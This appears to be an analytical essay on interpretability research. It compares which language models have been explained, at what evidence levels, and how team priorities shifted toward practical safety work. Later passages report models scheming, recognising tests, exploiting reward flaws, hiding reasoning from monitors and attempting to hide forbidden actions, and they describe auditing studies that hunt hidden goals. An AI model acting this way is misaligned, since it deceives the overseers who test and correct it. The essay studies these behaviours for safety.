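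ARC replies that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so a complete explanation of one must cover abilities at least this complicated, whether or not it resembles the small models. This is a strong argument against expecting complete explanations of large models soon. It matters less for narrower questions, such as why Opus answered in Russian, which Anthropic's researchers settled without fully explaining any part of the model.

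## The cases compared: understanding, compute, access and publicity

Researchers have fully explained only very small models, but they have found concepts in models with a trillion parameters. The table lists the main models they have partly explained since 2022, in order of publication. Evidence levels range from 1, finding a concept in the activations, to 4, showing that the traced parts reproduce the behavior by themselves.

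| Year | Model | Parameters | What researchers explained | Level | Share explained | Compute used | Own employer's model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-2 small | 117 million | Choosing between two names | 4, with qualifications | 87% of the average logit difference | Not reported | No |
| 2023 | Chinchilla | 70 billion | Finding the letter for a multiple-choice answer | 2, and 3 for the last steps | 80% of the positive contribution to the right letter | Not reported | Yes |
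| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Not published | Concepts at one layer | 1, and 2 for steered features | At least 65% of the variance | Not published | Yes |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | Not published | Concepts at one layer | 1 | Equivalent to 10% of training compute | Not published | Yes |
| 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | Concepts at three layers | 1 | 77% to 81% of the variance, measured on the 2B model | About 6 × 10²² operations for the whole family | Yes |
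| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published | Rhymes, state capitals, line breaks | 3 | Some insight on a quarter of prompts | Not published | Yes |
| 2025 | Weight-sparse transformer | About 400 million, with 400,000 nonzero | Closing a quotation in Python | 4 | About 86% probability on the right answer | 100 to 1,000 times that of a dense model | Yes |
| 2026 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | Concepts at one layer | 1, and 2 for steered features | Not given | 480 GPU-hours to collect activations | No |
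| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not published | A planned rhyme, the language of a reply | 2 for the rhyme, 1 for the language | 60% to 80% of the variance | Not published | Yes |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | What single neurons respond to | 1 | About 90% of neuron poles | Not published | No |

The percentages explained can't be used to rank these models, because they are shares of different things. The 87% for GPT-2 small is a share of the gap between the scores for two names. The 90% for Qwen3-32B is a share of neuron poles, regardless of how much each pole contributes to any behavior. Only the GPT-4 figure is measured against the model's overall ability, and it is by far the lowest.

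Bushnaq argues that this is typical. By his estimate, inserting a good sparse autoencoder at one layer usually makes a language model perform about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Most papers report loss on a linear scale, which obscures this because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Tracing a circuit of features requires autoencoders at several layers at once, which could do more damage.

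### A different record at each level

The largest-model record has a different holder at almost every level of evidence:

| Level | Largest model of published size | Closed model with the best claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept found | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 2. Changing it changes the output | Kimi K2 Thinking, for a few features | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 3. Steps traced | Chinchilla, 70 billion, for the last steps only | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
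| 4. Traced parts reproduce the behavior | Pythia, 2.8 billion | None |

Kimi K3 is the largest model at level 1 if Cammarata's remark about "similar results" in it counts without separate figures. The level 4 entry comes from the study that looked for the name-choosing circuit in Pythia models of several sizes. Automated searches have also found circuits that score well in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but these are lists of connections, and they don't explain a behavior until someone works out what the connections compute.

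Among models of published size, the largest at level 4 is about 1/360 the size of the largest at level 1. The exact sizes of the closed models are unpublished, but Anthropic sold Haiku as its lightweight model, so the company's most detailed traces come from the small end of its range.

### How far behind the largest models?

The record means more when compared with the largest model of its time. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, lists Google's PaLM as having 540 billion parameters. PaLM was the largest dense language model of 2022, so for GPT-2 small the ratio that year was

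540 billion / 117 million ≈ 4,600.

The ratio was about 42 for the 13-billion-parameter model in the induction-heads study, which reached only level 1. Counting mixture-of-experts models would widen both gaps, because some already had more than a trillion parameters.

In 2023 PaLM was still the largest dense model of known size, and Chinchilla cut the parameter ratio to 540 / 70 ≈ 7.7. The ratio of training compute was only about 4, since PaLM's training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations and Chinchilla's about 6 × 10²³. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its size, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 35 times as many as Chinchilla's. The compute ratio for 2023 is therefore about 4 or about 35, depending on whether an estimate for a closed model counts.

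Since 2024 the ratio has mostly been impossible to calculate. Anthropic has not published the number of parameters in Claude 3 Sonnet, the explained model, and the number in the largest model of the same year is also unknown. Estimates of training compute can partly substitute for parameter counts, but they are much less certain for a mid-sized model than for a famous flagship.

The ratio of the largest model's size to that of the largest understood model can still be calculated if only open-weight models are counted. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the largest open-weight models when Goodfire described its work on it, so at levels 1 and 2 the ratio was close to 1. At level 3 it was about 14, using Chinchilla's partial trace. At level 4 it was about 360, or 8,500 if GPT-2 small is the only acceptable example. Researchers can therefore find concepts in models about as large as the largest open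 ones, but can explain how models use those concepts only in much smaller ones.

### What more compute and better engineering can explain

If compute and engineering drove the record, researchers should have been able to reach larger models without new ideas. In several cases they did:

- From GPT-2 small to Chinchilla, the main tools were still patching and measuring each component's direct contribution. The evidence became weaker.
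- From a one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet, the tool was still a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic's own comparison with rocketry was about engineering.
- From Gemma 2 27B to DeepSeek R1 and then Kimi K2 Thinking, the main obstacle was running the model fast enough.

The attribution graphs for Haiku needed a new method, which raised the evidence to level 3 on a lightweight model. Sparse training was also new, and it reached level 4 on a model too weak for practical use. The main exception to this pattern is natural language autoencoders, a new method that was applied to a large model but produced level 2 evidence at best.

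Compute and engineering account for most of the growth at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, compute has mostly limited growth, as when the Gemma Scope 2 team trained cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a similar lesson from its own work. The team wrote that people had cleared a basic hurdle by scaling autoencoders to frontier models and showing that "nothing broke". But in the first six months after the one-layer study, the team learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activation readable, which was why it had taken up the method. In 2023, a skeptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* had advised researchers to test the field's central hopes before extending "mediocre-quality results" to bigger models.

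### Who could study which model

Everyone in the table who studied a closed model worked for the company that owned it. Redwood Research could trace a circuit in GPT-2 small only because OpenAI had released the parameters, and Goodfire could study Kimi and Qwen only because their developers had done the same. An outside group with a better method than Anthropic's could not have set a record on Claude, so the record depends partly on who has access to the models.

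Limited access also makes results harder to check. Nanda reproduced the main findings about Claude's workspace on an open Qwen model, and other researchers found Chinchilla's answer-picking heads in smaller open models. Such replications show that a mechanism is common, but they don't confirm the original account of the closed model. Conversely, in a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters regretted that nobody outside the labs can tell whether the neuron results from open models apply to models with unpublished architectures. The author still expected at least some of the work to transfer.

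Even researchers at AI labs sometimes publish work on open-weight models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) both list Anthropic as their affiliation, but they tested neurons in such models for *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Outsiders can reproduce these results, which partly makes up for the models being smaller.

Access can't be the whole explanation, because the companies with the most access did not always study their largest models. Anthropic published attribution graphs for Haiku while selling larger models, and OpenAI's interpretability group trained small, sparse models from scratch. Ownership determines who can attempt a record and when the public hears about it, but it has less to do with how thoroughly a behavior is explained.

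### Announcements, press coverage and chosen prompts

The researchers behind the largest records have usually stated the limits of their work plainly. But the limits are less prominent than the claims:

| Work | Prominent claim | Limit stated in the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | Scaling up was like going from a backyard rocket to a Saturn V | The list of features is probably orders of magnitude short, even for one layer |
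| GPT-4, 2024 | "Extracting Concepts from GPT-4" | Many activations of random features fit no single concept |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025 | "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" | The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts |
| Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3, 2026 | "We can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters" | The essay is a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits |

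Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that recent progress made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". The essay set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model through interpretability by 2027. But it also said that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. Even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most 3% of that number.

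The essay also simplified the best-known result. It described how Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but left out the direct connection from Dallas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues found in the same graph. Haiku probably combines two-step reasoning with a memorized shortcut, but a reader of the essay would think it uses only the two steps.

Press coverage adds to the effect. The Information reported Sam Altman's interest in Cammarata's neuron research during acquisition talks. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, wrote that the field had generated "enormous hype" as it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

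Publicity may also affect the results by influencing what researchers choose to study. Lieberum and colleagues used the six exam topics on which Chinchilla did especially well. Gao's group explained three tasks whose circuits looked simple. These choices are sensible for early work, and the researchers disclosed them, but they matter here because a model counts toward the record once someone has explained any behavior in it.

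The arithmetic makes this a very weak requirement. If a method works on a fraction p of prompts and researchers try n unrelated prompts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A method that works on 25% of prompts, as was the case for Haiku, has a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. One that works on only 1% of prompts still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300. The record therefore can't distinguish between these methods. It could keep rising even if methods became less reliable with each increase in model size.

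This doesn't show that publicity caused the growth in size, since companies would have had good reasons to study their own products anyway. Publicity better explains why the record seems to measure understanding, because people remember the product name and the striking example but forget the quarter of prompts.

### What the record is good for

The record did settle the serious doubt about whether interpretability methods work beyond toy networks. That doubt was reasonable in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of their toy model carried over. Researchers then used the methods on larger models and found recognizable structure in every one they tried. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the more optimistic side argued that everything inside a model could have been a mess, and that induction heads and a neuron for French text show that not everything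 is.

The skeptics answered that finding structure is easier than explaining it. From their own experiments, they estimated that replacing induction heads with code that does strict induction would recover only 10% to 20% of the performance lost by removing the heads. They also suspected that the French neuron does something more specific than detect French, because models have several such neurons and these can't all be doing the same job. A record at level 1 is good evidence against the view that models are a mess inside, but it doesn't answer this objection.

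The stronger case for studying large models is practical, because safety researchers need to understand the models people use, and some behavior doesn't occur in small ones. Google DeepMind's team lists scheming, awareness of being tested, and exploiting flaws in the reward among the behaviors that recent models show hints of and earlier ones did not, so researchers could not have studied them in GPT-2 small.

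Results on deployed models have been useful even when the evidence behind them was modest. Anthropic's researchers understood very little about how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizes tests, but steering against that awareness still exposed misbehavior that the tests had missed. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, natural language autoencoders revealed unspoken awareness of tests during the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. For auditing, a level 2 result on the model being audited is more useful than a level 4 result on a model nobody uses.

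That argument supports studying deployed models, which are usually large, but their size adds nothing to the argument. A team that found out why a popular small model gives dangerous medical advice would help more people than one that labeled features in a trillion-parameter model with few users.

### How the leading teams now judge themselves

Neither of the two largest company teams now treats full reverse-engineering as its main goal or judges itself by model size. On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda, who leads the team, had already told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead.

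The team now starts with a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe, which it calls a North Star. It then chooses a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that measures progress on that problem. For example, if the North Star is to stop models from acting differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress this behavior in a current model that shows it. Researchers try simple methods first, such as prompting or probes, and develop new ones only if those fail. They can still explore out of curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm what they found.

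Google DeepMind's researchers made the change partly because they were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including their own. They also expected that components that compensate for one another would keep spoiling experiments. Today's models work through long conversations and tool use, which makes their computation much harder to follow. The researchers saw no sign that training models to be readable would become efficient enough for frontier models. They still regard full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but would judge it by its results on tasks rather than by reconstruction error.

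Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as control. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it. A claim about a mechanism can also serve as a task if it makes a risky prediction. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, researchers can test whether removing it makes the model comply. The team warns that researchers can overfit to any task. A lie detector that catches only a model that writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss strategic deception.

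Commenters on Google DeepMind's forum post disagreed about what would be lost. One argued that asking for a path to impact within ten years would steer people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest, incremental work and that safety doesn't require a deep theory of intelligence. A long-time critic of the field thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of deference to a few leading figures.

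*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the narrower objection that interpretability methods need more resources than black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, but compete on the same scores under the pragmatic approach. Work then survives if it beats the black-box baseline, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The essay gives natural language autoencoders as an example that fails in two ways, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a sentence and the sentence may be false. It concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

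This objection is right about incentives, but a method can both solve a practical problem and teach researchers something true about the model. When Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, the autoencoder's text did both by helping lead Anthropic's researchers to the faulty training data.

Anthropic described a similar change a year after Google DeepMind did. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team's main focus had been a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction. The change is more striking because Jack Lindsey also led the study of Haiku's attribution graphs.

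One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Inspecting activations could help catch what the written reasoning misses. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators then need to know what the model was representing when it acted. These questions concern specific incidents in deployed models, so they don't require a full account of the network, and a result on a smaller model may be useless.

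Shone and Dunlap applied the same practical standard to neurons, which they chose by their descriptions and the texts that activate them, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find behavior that others had hidden in a model. This is useful evidence about Cammarata's claim, because a made-up description should not help find harmful text. The results also make the 90% figure less impressive, since a simple classifier usually detects harmful text better.

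### A repaired measure

Practical tasks don't replace a measure of understanding, because a team can solve a task without understanding much. A better version of the largest-model record would hold more things constant:

1. Fix the behavior, and choose the prompts before looking for a mechanism.
2. Fix the level of evidence, including the exact test.
3. Report the share explained over all the prompts, failures included.
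4. Compare model sizes only between results that match on the behavior and the test.

Choosing the prompts and the test in advance matters most. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the Alpaca study, argues in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* that researchers should register their criteria for success beforehand and accept the result if their work doesn't meet them. He praises Redwood Research for doing this in its interpretability work and for concluding that the problem was very hard.

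The share explained also depends on how broadly a researcher studies a component. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of two negative name movers in the circuit found by Wang and colleagues. Later researchers studied it on ordinary text and concluded that it suppresses copying in general. According to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, that description accounts for 77% of the head's effect, but a more specific version accounts for only 30% to 40%. An honest report would give both figures, which cover only one of the model's 144 heads.

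Applied to the choice between two names, the repaired measure gives much slower growth than the usual record:

| What is held constant | 2022 | Largest since | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name, with removal of a few heads ruining it (level 2) | GPT-2 small, 117 million | Qwen2.5 7B | 60-fold |
| Choosing a name, with the circuit alone doing most of the task (level 4) | GPT-2 small, 117 million | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 24-fold |
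| Level 1 only, any behavior | Induction-heads model, 13 billion | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | 77-fold |
| Nothing | GPT-2 small, 117 million | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | 8,500-fold |

Most of the 8,500-fold growth comes from comparing a level 4 result in 2022 with a level 1 result in 2026. At a constant level, growth is 24-fold to 77-fold, which is still substantial for four years. Even the level 4 row compares the studies only roughly, because they overwrote the rest of the model in different ways, and Miller and colleagues showed that such differences can change a circuit's score completely.

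The rhyme study allows a comparison between closed models, although nobody outside Anthropic can quantify it. The level 2 record moved from Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, because changing the planned word changed the rhyme in both. The level 3 record has not moved, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not trace what produced the plan in Opus or how Opus used it. The lower success rate on Opus doesn't show that the larger model is harder to control, because it comes from one couplet and a different kind of intervention. Running the 25 poems from the Haiku study on Opus with a fixed method would take Anthropic few resources and would be more informative about scaling than another record.

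The repaired measure also has a weakness. Large models are worth studying for what GPT-2 small can't do, so a field that tracked only name-choosing could improve for years without explaining anything new. A skeptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* proposed a test that avoids this problem. Researchers would pick a task that a large model does vastly better than a small one, explain how the large model does it, and add the explanation to the small model. If the small model then closed 80% of the gap, the explanation would have captured something the large model gained from its size.
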